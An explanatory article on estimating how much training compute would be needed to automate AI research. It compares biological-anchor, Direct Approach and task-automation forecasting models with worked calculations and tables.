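# How much training compute would it take to automate AI research?

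## What the estimates measure

AI researchers try to make AI systems better. They think up changes to a model, write code to test them, run experiments on large clusters of computer chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. AI systems already do part of this work. Forecasters have been trying for several years to estimate when AI will do nearly all of it, because that could speed up every later advance.

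Some forecasters predict when AI research will be automated by first estimating the compute requirement, the amount of computation a company must put into training an AI system before that system can do the research. They then estimate when a company could supply that much. Published figures for the requirement differ by many factors of ten, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they use different units and milestones.

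### Training runs and their size

A current AI model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights that determine how strongly simple processing units affect one another. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. Developers feed the network examples, calculate the error in its output, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error. The whole process, from random weights to finished model, is called a training run.

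Training a model is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the training run. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Fifty thousand chips that each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running continuously for 90 days, would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

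Totals of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how fast AI might advance, cites estimates of about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its GPT-4, a difference of about four OOMs.

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Its average prediction error is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts.

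Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the pretrained model. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make whatever earned the reward more likely. The reward can come from people rating answers or, in mathematics and programming, from a computer checking the result or running the code. The same experts found that progress came mostly from larger pretraining runs before January 2025, and has since come increasingly from this later stage of training and from letting models compute for longer when in use.

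Training compute covers both stages, so a trillion operations used for reading text count the same as a trillion used for practising programming tasks, though the two may teach a model very different things. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, complicates the count further. Training the small model takes little compute, but its ability owes much to the computation that went into the larger model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, writes in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

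Forecasters still use training compute as a guide to ability, with some reason. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 tests into one scale of ability and found that models' scores on it rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of their training compute. The paper left distilled models out of its analysis of training efficiency, for the reason just given.

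### Effective compute and the base year

Two training runs that use the same compute can produce models of very different ability, because developers keep finding better network designs and training procedures. Software efficiency measures how many times less compute current methods need than older ones to reach the same capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as f if the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new method needs only C / f.

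Ho and colleagues estimate such gains from data. They model ability as k × log(training compute) + b, where k is the return to more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays constant, the compute needed for any given ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Their central estimate of this factor is about 6, with a range of 1 to 50.

Effective compute multiplies the two quantities:

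E = C × S

Effective compute is training compute (C) multiplied by software efficiency (S). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software might be worth ten used with 2020 software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same product but warns that it oversimplifies.

S is a ratio relative to a base year, in which it equals 1 by definition. Choosing a different base year changes a run's effective compute, even though the run itself is the same. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that software improved threefold a year over the four years between the two OpenAI models, or about 80-fold in total.

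| | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, base year 2019 | Effective compute, base year 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

GPT-4 has about 900,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2 in either column. The absolute numbers differ between the columns by a factor of 80, so a comparison that took one figure from each would be off by that factor.

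Requirements shift in the same way. Suppose someone estimates that a milestone would take R FLOP with the algorithms of year y, and that software improves by a factor of g each year. With the algorithms of n years later, the same milestone takes

R(y + n) = R(y) / gⁿ

A hypothetical requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 algorithms becomes 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2024 algorithms if g is 3. Over ten years, the same requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if g is 3 and to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP if g is 6. An updated estimate therefore depends on both the original author's view of the requirement and the updater's view of software progress. The updater can use software progress either to lower the requirement or to raise the effective compute of future runs, but doing both counts the same progress twice.

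The formula assumes that g is the same for runs of every size, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it varies with scale. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design, to reach a modest level of text prediction and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The formula also implies that gains multiply, but a set of improvements that should have given a combined factor of 21.7 gave 7.9. These runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the size of the error at the frontier is unknown, but a rate of progress measured at one scale is an unreliable guide to the rate at another.

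S also depends on which test defines "the same capability". A new method might cut the compute needed for a given coding score tenfold, but cut the compute needed for a given score in some other skill by much less. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and in 2026 its website began to show an index of benchmark scores by default instead of effective compute. The group assumes that each OOM of training compute adds a fixed number of points to the index.

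"Effective compute" has a second meaning in the literature. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the research labour that a company gets by running AI systems it has already trained, measured in human researchers. This labour grows when the company buys more chips to run its models, whereas training compute affects which tasks a model can do at all. Tadepalli argues that neither can substitute for the other, and gives the example that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

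### The milestones

"Automating AI research" can mean at least four things. The least demanding is the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's earlier *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives a more measurable definition. An AI is an Automated Coder if a present-day AI company that had no human coders, and let the AI use 5% of its compute, would work as fast as the same company with its human coders and no AI. Other staff still decide what to build. The group's previous milestone, the "superhuman coder", was much harder to reach. The AI had to match a company with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times faster.

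A less clear-cut milestone is the automation of 99% of AI research tasks, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, forecasts in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In METR's model, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it, so the forecast needs a threshold just below 100%. Even if AI did 99% of the work instantly, research would go only 100 times faster if people did the remaining 1% at their usual pace.

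The percentage also depends on what counts as one task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks, from monitoring training runs to maintaining chip clusters. If the list had sixty entries of equal weight, each would be more than 1% of the total. A finer or coarser list would change what counts as 99%.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) does all of a company's AI research without needing human researchers. It has the abilities of an Automated Coder plus research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. The AI Futures Project requires it to match a company whose researchers are all as skilled as the company's best researcher.

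The most demanding milestone covers the whole economy. Davidson's version is an AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Cognitive tasks are those that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, including the mental part of a plumber's job. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which also requires enough chips to run as many copies of the AI as there are people to replace. Whether there would be enough chips can't be determined from training compute alone. The AI Futures Project has a similarly broad milestone, but it requires the AI to match top experts rather than ordinary professionals.

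An estimate for one of these milestones does not apply to another, because each requires abilities that the easier ones do not. A system that writes all of a company's code could still choose poor experiments, and one that chooses excellent experiments could know little about tax law. Nobody has established how much more compute the harder abilities require, and the difference may be several orders of magnitude.

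A system that can perform every cognitive task can also do AI research, so the compute required for the broad milestone is an upper limit on the compute required for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The compute required for an Automated Coder is a lower limit. These limits hold only if the figures use the same base year. The 99% milestone is harder to place in this order because METR's model has a single scale of research ability and does not represent taste separately. Kwa, who built the model, interprets its forecasts as covering the period up to an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, without choosing between them.

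### The question as an inequality

With a milestone and a base year fixed, the question becomes a comparison of two numbers. Let R be the compute requirement, C the largest training run that a company could carry out by about 2030, and S the software efficiency of that time relative to the base year. The milestone is within reach if

R < C × S

The choice of base year doesn't affect the comparison as long as R and S use the same one, because a later base year divides both sides by the same amount. Forecasters are still uncertain about both sides, so the useful answer is a probability that R is less than C × S. That probability depends on their best guess for each side and on how wide a range they allow around it.

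Anyone who asks the question this way assumes that R exists. Davidson explicitly assumes that some amount of compute, perhaps enormous, would have been enough to train an AI for all cognitive tasks with the ideas of 2020, if experts had had two to five years to experiment with that compute and design the training run. Later discoveries only reduce the amount. For the milestones inside AI research, the corresponding assumption is that enough compute, with current kinds of methods and steady improvements to them, would produce an AI that can do the work. Some people doubt this, for instance because current models do not keep learning from experience as people do.

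The assumption allows for new ideas, which are treated as increases in S. It fails if the old methods can't produce an essential ability at any scale. S would then be infinite for that ability, and no finite amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Reaching the milestone also depends on data. Davidson's framework doesn't model data separately, and the AI Futures Project assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. If good training tasks become scarce, a company could have the estimated compute and still not reach the milestone.

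## Estimates based on the human brain and on text prediction

The requirement R is much harder to estimate than the other side of that comparison, because nobody can observe it until some AI reaches the milestone. In 2020 no AI system could do research tasks even badly, so forecasters had to estimate R from other evidence. Some started from the human brain, the one system that certainly can do the work. Researchers at Epoch AI later started from how language models get better at predicting text as their training runs grow.

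### Early comparisons with the brain

Forecasters compared computers with brains long before anyone trained a large neural network. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), estimated how much computation the retina does, scaled that up to the whole brain, and got about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), judged 10¹⁶ operations per second enough to match the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power, and in 2009 named 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI.

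Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second in 2011, but human-level AI did not follow, because a fast computer still needs a program. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, made this objection to Moravec. Moravec's estimate left out the computation needed for training.

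### The biological anchors report

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated training compute instead of speed. At the time, she worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Her estimate is of the compute needed to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with 2020 algorithms and the same two to five years of design work that Davidson allows.

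She defines a transformative model as one whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by making the economy grow ten times faster. It might do a wide range of jobs, or it might be an "automated scientist/engineer" that does the hardest parts of research and quickly absorbs new ideas. This is close to a Superhuman AI Researcher and well beyond an Automated Coder, so her figures are better read as an upper bound on the compute needed for an Automated Coder.

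Cotra compared this training run with six biological quantities, or anchors. For each anchor, she estimated a range of FLOP and the probability that the anchor was the right guide.

The lifetime anchor is the computation that one brain does between infancy and its most productive years. Cotra puts the brain's speed at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Behind this figure are the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each of which passes a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second, and a guess at how many FLOP one signal is worth. Growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years:

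10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Counting only the years up to age 18 gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the choice of age makes little difference. The assumed speed of the brain matters far more. Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2020 report on that speed Cotra draws on, thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, which would put the total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

Cotra doesn't expect a machine to learn as efficiently as a child, so she multiplies the total by about 1,000. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, on about 10,000 lifetimes of play. Neither system came close to doing a person's work. Babies may also be born with abilities that a machine would have to learn, such as recognizing faces or predicting how objects move. Engineered versions of things found in nature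 also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as the natural ones. Cotra calls her choice of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrary".

Cotra thought even the resulting 10²⁷ FLOP was too low, because if it were right, there was a good chance that some company could have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. She therefore ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar, for every anchor, and gave less probability to figures between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸. Later models have added to the evidence against low estimates. GPT-4 could not replace a researcher, although its training used about 20 times the computation of a human lifetime. If software improved threefold a year, that training was equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

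Three of the anchors, which together carry most of the weight, use the brain only as a guide to the size of the model. Cotra then works out the training compute from the way neural networks learn:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model does per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. P is the number of weights, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the length of one example in subjective seconds, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. It is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

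One of her examples is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹, and one hour of play per example. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, her estimates from existing networks, the run takes

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 2020 prices this would have cost about $200 million, which in her view explains why nobody had done it.

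For a transformative model she sets F at 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's computing speed, to allow for less efficient designs. Networks of the time used between 1 and 100 FLOP per weight to process each input, and a model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. She settles on about 30 FLOP per weight per second. Dividing F by this figure gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, roughly the number of synapses in the brain.

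Cotra describes the remaining factor, the horizon length, as her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers everything from one subjective second to several years plausible, and a horizon ten times longer requires ten times as much compute. The horizon could be long because a transformative model would need to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. Humans acquired this ability through natural selection, where a change takes a generation to show its effect, so training a machine to learn as well might take examples that are months or years long.

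The case for short horizons is that people can reward a step now because they expect it to help later, that long arguments consist of short steps, and that skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. Cotra estimates about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, with a median of 32 seconds, about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for medium horizons, with a median of 8.8 hours, and about 10³⁸ FLOP for long horizons, with a median of one year. Multiplying her central inputs for the medium case gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, whereas her figure of 3 × 10³⁴ is the median of a simulation that draws every input from a range.

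The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizons but reduces the number of weights to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes of information in human DNA. The rationale is that evolution was a search among small genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might find a similarly compact description. The median estimate is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubts that anyone could design such a network quickly, because it would do millions of FLOP per weight per second, while ordinary networks do a few dozen. She also notes that a mouse's genome is as large as a human's. On this hypothesis, a mouse-sized model that quickly learns new games would have cost a couple of million dollars, but researchers had tried and failed to build such fast learners.

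For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in the brains of all animals since the first neurons. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She takes a nematode, a tiny worm that does about 10⁴ FLOP per second, as the average ancestor, and assumes that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second and 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. Researchers could probably use less compute than evolution did, because they could use smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability, but she keeps the median at 10⁴¹, partly to make up for anything she may have left out.

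### The combined distribution

| Anchor | Median, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Probability | Halving time of the requirement | Largest gain from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2 OOMs |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 2 OOMs |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 3 OOMs |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 3 OOMs |
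| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 4 OOMs |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 5 OOMs |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% | – | – |

The anchors below the medium horizon have a combined probability of 35%, as do the possibilities above it, so the median of the whole distribution must lie near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, although the anchors' medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude. Davidson later took the compute requirement in his model from this work.

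The last two columns contain Cotra's assumptions about software, which mattered as much as the anchors. Her main evidence was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative tasks because researchers can't tune a program directly to a task that no model can yet do, as they can to an image benchmark. With a halving time of two years, the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.4 a year.

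Progress in language models has been much faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. Even the slow end of their 90% interval, 22 months, is a shorter halving time than any Cotra assumed.

With Cotra's two-year halving time, the medium-horizon requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 to about 10³³ in 2030. If software instead improved threefold a year, the requirement would fall to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, but she limits the total reduction to three orders of magnitude. The requirement would reach that limit, 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, in 2026 and stay there.

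Cotra combined the compute requirement with forecasts of chip prices and spending to estimate about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47% before 2050, according to Epoch AI's summary. Two years later, she moved her median to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the error in the dates to software. That leaves the compute requirement itself largely untested. Training runs are now large enough to provide evidence against the lifetime anchor, but not against the medium- or long-horizon anchors.

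### Objections to the anchors

Yudkowsky denies that the amount of computation in brains is informative about AI. He argues that a machine that works on other principles might need a vastly different amount, and that a new idea could change the amount suddenly instead of by a steady percentage. In the dialogue that Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky tests the assumption of steady progress against the past. If algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient, researchers with the techniques from before deep learning and 50 times as much computation should have been able to match the AI of 2021. He thought they plainly could not have. If he is right, S is a large multiplier when a new kind of method arrives, and an estimate of the compute needed with old algorithms means little.

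Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra did not make about how transformative AI will come about. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, because if brute-force training would work with some amount of compute, a better idea can only bring the date forward.

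This is a fair defence of the report as an upper limit. But the chance of automating research by 2030 depends on how much probability lies at the low end of the distribution, and an upper limit reveals little about that. The defence also doesn't help if brute-force training fails at every affordable scale. Cotra gives this case some weight by assigning 10% to "more than any anchor".

Events since 2020 haven't settled the disagreement either. Alexander wrote in 2026 that AI had improved through larger training runs and steady software gains, as Cotra expected, and that no new paradigm had appeared. A rejoinder on the forum LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that models that compute for longer when in use are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 took less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas training compute grew about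 a hundredfold between earlier generations. If so, much of the recent progress did not come from training compute, the quantity Cotra tracked.

The rejoinder objects mainly to the estimate of how much computation nematodes do. It argues that this number has no bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that produces and keeps it is no longer measuring anything relevant. Rough estimates work when each input is off by about a factor of two, because five such errors typically combine into a factor of less than five, but they fail when an input might be off by any amount. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result.

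The symmetry of Cotra's probabilities supports this claim for the median, but not for the edges of the distribution. Dropping the evolution anchor and the 10% for "more than any anchor", then scaling up the rest, raises the combined probability of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors from 25% to 31%. This increase is in the part of the distribution that matters for 2030, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about horizon length.

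Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not of the tasks the finished model can do, and she expected that models might learn long tasks from short examples. Alexander confuses these two lengths when he argues in Astral Codex Ten that the short-horizon anchor has already failed because AI systems now do tasks that take people hours and yet are not transformative. The test of the anchor is whether a training run equivalent to about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces a transformative model.

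Another objection to the evolution anchor is that Cotra counted only the animals' brains, while a simulation of evolution would also have to compute their surroundings. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* replied that one graphics card for each human-sized creature might be enough to simulate the surroundings. Ten billion cards at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each would provide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. Cotra allowed 10²⁵ for the brains, so by this estimate the total would less than double.

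### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, an estimate that doesn't rely on biology. A model that learned in pretraining to predict human writing well enough could also produce writing that readers can't distinguish from a person's. Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if it could do this for the length of a scientific paper, it could probably do scientific work. They therefore estimate how much compute would reduce the prediction error enough for that.

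Researchers at DeepMind had measured in 2022 how pretraining loss falls as models and their training texts grow. Their formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because human writing is never fully predictable. Epoch AI uses A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 as its central values.

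The step from loss to imitation uses the excess loss, δ = L − E. Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text and knows exactly how likely a human, and how likely the model, would be to write each token. If a human wrote the text, each token shifts the judge's log-odds towards "human" by δ on average. The shifts add up to k × δ over k tokens. A judge who begins undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 on this scale. The judge therefore needs about

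k = 2.2 / δ tokens

A smaller excess loss means that the model can write for longer before the judge notices.

A human judge would need more text than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI polled its staff on how many times more, and the median answer was 53. It also asked them how long the imitation must hold up before the model could transform the economy. Their answers centre on about 21,000 tokens, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

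With the middle values, a human needs 21,000 tokens and the ideal judge needs about 400, so δ must be about 0.0055. By the same formula, the DeepMind researchers' largest model, Chinchilla, had an excess loss of about 0.23, so the ideal judge would spot it within about 10 tokens and a person within about 500.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a model with N weights trained on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Reaching 0.0055 with the least compute takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ weights and 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens of text, or about 10³⁴ FLOP. Barnett's central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

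Small changes to the inputs change this result a lot. Because loss falls slowly with scale, the required compute grows as the 6.5th power of the length of the imitation, so an imitation ten times as long takes about three million times the compute. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, within the ranges that Epoch AI considers.

| Assumption | Compute requirement (FLOP) |
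|---|---|
| All middle values | 10³⁴ |
| Imitation must last 2,000 tokens | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Imitation must last 222,000 tokens | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Human judge needs 290 times the ideal judge's text | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Human judge needs 10 times the ideal judge's text | 6 × 10³⁸ |
| α and β both 0.05 higher | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| α and β both 0.05 lower | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

The middle value is close to the centre of Cotra's distribution, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match is weak support for either method. The judge's skill and the length of the text are matters of opinion, and the estimate assumes that the scaling law holds for about ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest run in the DeepMind study. A training run of this size would also need far more text than the public web contains.

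### Why it is an upper limit, and what it leaves out

Epoch AI describes the result as a "soft upper bound". Imitating people well enough to fool a judge is one way to automate their reasoning, but developers may find a way that takes less compute. A judge can also recognise a model by traits that don't matter for research, such as odd word choices, and removing all of them takes additional compute. An AI that wrote excellent code in a recognisably artificial style would fail the test but still be an Automated Coder.

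To turn the upper limit into a best guess, Epoch AI moves the whole distribution closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time. It keeps five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs), a fraction chosen by judgement. For example, a requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP is nine OOMs above 10²⁵, and the adjustment cuts this to about 6.4 OOMs, or roughly 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which lowers the requirement by a factor of about 400. Epoch AI then makes low requirements less likely, since runs of 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Combining the result with its projections of spending, chips and software gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI cautions that this figure comes from an extrapolation and is not its considered view.

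In some respects, though, the test is easier than research. The DeepMind researchers fitted their formula to models that learned from internet text, and a model that could perfectly imitate the average web page could not necessarily imitate a scientist. Epoch AI acknowledges this mismatch and tries to allow for it in its choice of inputs. A published paper also leaves out most of the work behind it. A model could report an experiment that nobody ran, and a judge who saw only the text could not tell. To do AI research, the model would have to choose an experiment, run it and react to surprising results. It would therefore have to imitate the researcher's whole working process, for which much less text exists.

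The last objection is that two models with nearly the same loss may differ a lot in how useful they are to a research team. Predicting most tokens takes knowledge of spelling, grammar and common facts, and few tokens depend on whether a step in a proof is valid or a program has a bug. A model can therefore improve greatly on those few while its average loss hardly changes.

Barnett and Besiroglu's method avoids this problem by requiring an excess loss so small that hardly any human ability could still be missing over the chosen length of text. The method can therefore give an upper bound on training compute, but not an estimate for abilities that appear earlier. The scaling law is consistent with a model writing most of a company's code at a loss far above 0.0055 + E, and also with a model needing a loss close to that value to do so.

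## Models in which tasks are automated at different levels of compute

The biological anchors and the Direct Approach both estimate the compute needed for an AI that can do everything. A much less capable AI can still do part of a researcher's work, which speeds up progress on the rest. Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, modeled this in 2023 with a curve that gives the share of cognitive tasks AI could readily perform at each level of effective compute. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020.

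### The shape of the curve

Davidson sets the curve with two estimates. The first is the training compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, for which his median is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He gets this by adding one order of magnitude to Cotra's distribution, because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. The second is the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more compute it takes to automate 100% of tasks than 20%. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, which puts 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP. He starts at 20% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could account for 5%, and because AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the economy.

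A formula in the model's code sets the rest of the curve. If T is the full requirement and G is the gap in OOMs, the compute needed is

- T / 10^(4G/7) for 50% of tasks
- T / 10^(8.5G/7) for 10%
- T / 10^(9.5G/7) for 5%
- T / 10^(1.5G) for the very first tasks

With Davidson's numbers, AI performs its first tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP and half of all tasks at about 5 × 10³³, which is about 0.5% of the compute needed for all tasks.

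Davidson estimates the gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks using evidence from AI systems and from brains. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would close the gap, which suggests five OOMs. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolated a long way, a tenfold larger brain would add 120 points, which seems more than enough to close the gap. A tenfold larger network might take 100 times the compute to train, so this suggests two OOMs. Chimpanzee brains have about a third as many synapses as human brains, and comparing the two species suggests a gap of one OOM.

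Davidson acknowledges that using evidence from brains means treating intelligence as a single scale. AI is far better at some tasks than at others, so it might do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. The gap in compute would be especially wide if the easy tasks needed only short training examples and the hard ones needed long ones. Lengthening the examples from ten seconds to a month would alone add more than five OOMs. But the gap could also be small, because most jobs consist of interconnected tasks that are hard to hand over one at a time. AI that could readily take over a fifth of the work might therefore need to be nearly good enough to take over all of it. Davidson considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight OOMs plausible.

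### Why AI research comes first

Davidson assumes that AI needs slightly less effective compute to automate cognitive tasks in software and hardware research than in the wider economy. Programming often has some of the features that he says make a task easier for AI: a lot of training data, answers that are often easier to check than to produce, and experiments in which a mistake rarely does much harm.

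AI companies can also use a new system in their own research sooner than other firms can adopt it, because they face fewer regulations there and don't have to persuade wary customers. This affects when AI does the research, but it doesn't lower the compute needed to train an AI that can do it.

In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates what share of AI research would be automated when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy. His cautious guess is also 20%, which would make research about 1.3 times as fast. His more aggressive guess is 40%, which would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

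In this model, automating AI research would therefore take less than 10³⁶ FLOP of training compute, but Davidson does not say how much less. He gives no separate figure for an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher.

### One step of the simulation

Suppose the largest training run has reached 10³² effective FLOP and AI can do 40% of research tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining 60%, which makes research at least 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times as productive. Companies can also run far more AI workers than they had people on the automated tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit how much this helps. Under Davidson's estimate of that limit, unlimited AI labour could multiply output by at most 1 / (1 − 0.4)³ ≈ 4.6. A shortage of chips for experiments can reduce the gain.

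The extra research improves the software. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If human effort alone makes cumulative effort grow by 25% a year, software efficiency grows by about 31% a year (all rates here are continuously compounded) and doubles in 2.2 years. If AI makes research 1.8 times as productive, cumulative effort at first grows by 45% a year and software efficiency by 56%, so efficiency doubles in about 1.2 years.

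After a year at that pace, software is about 1.75 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 1.37 times without AI's help, so the same chips and budget give a run with about 0.24 OOMs more effective compute. On Davidson's curve, this raises AI's share of the economy's cognitive tasks from 20% to about 24%. The automated share of research also rises, and the next step starts from that higher share. In the model, AI also speeds up chip design and economic growth, which increases the physical compute in the run.

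In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI's help with research shortens the time between 20% and 100% automation from about 12 years to 5. This feedback makes the effective compute of the largest training run grow faster, but doesn't change how much is required for full automation. If that requirement is fixed at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap between the compute needed for 20% and for 100% automation makes full automation come sooner, because AI starts to help with research at a lower level of compute.

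### What a lower requirement changes

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations that drew each input from a range. He then repeated them with the median requirement lowered from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Chance that AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Year, median requirement 10³⁶ | Year, median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |

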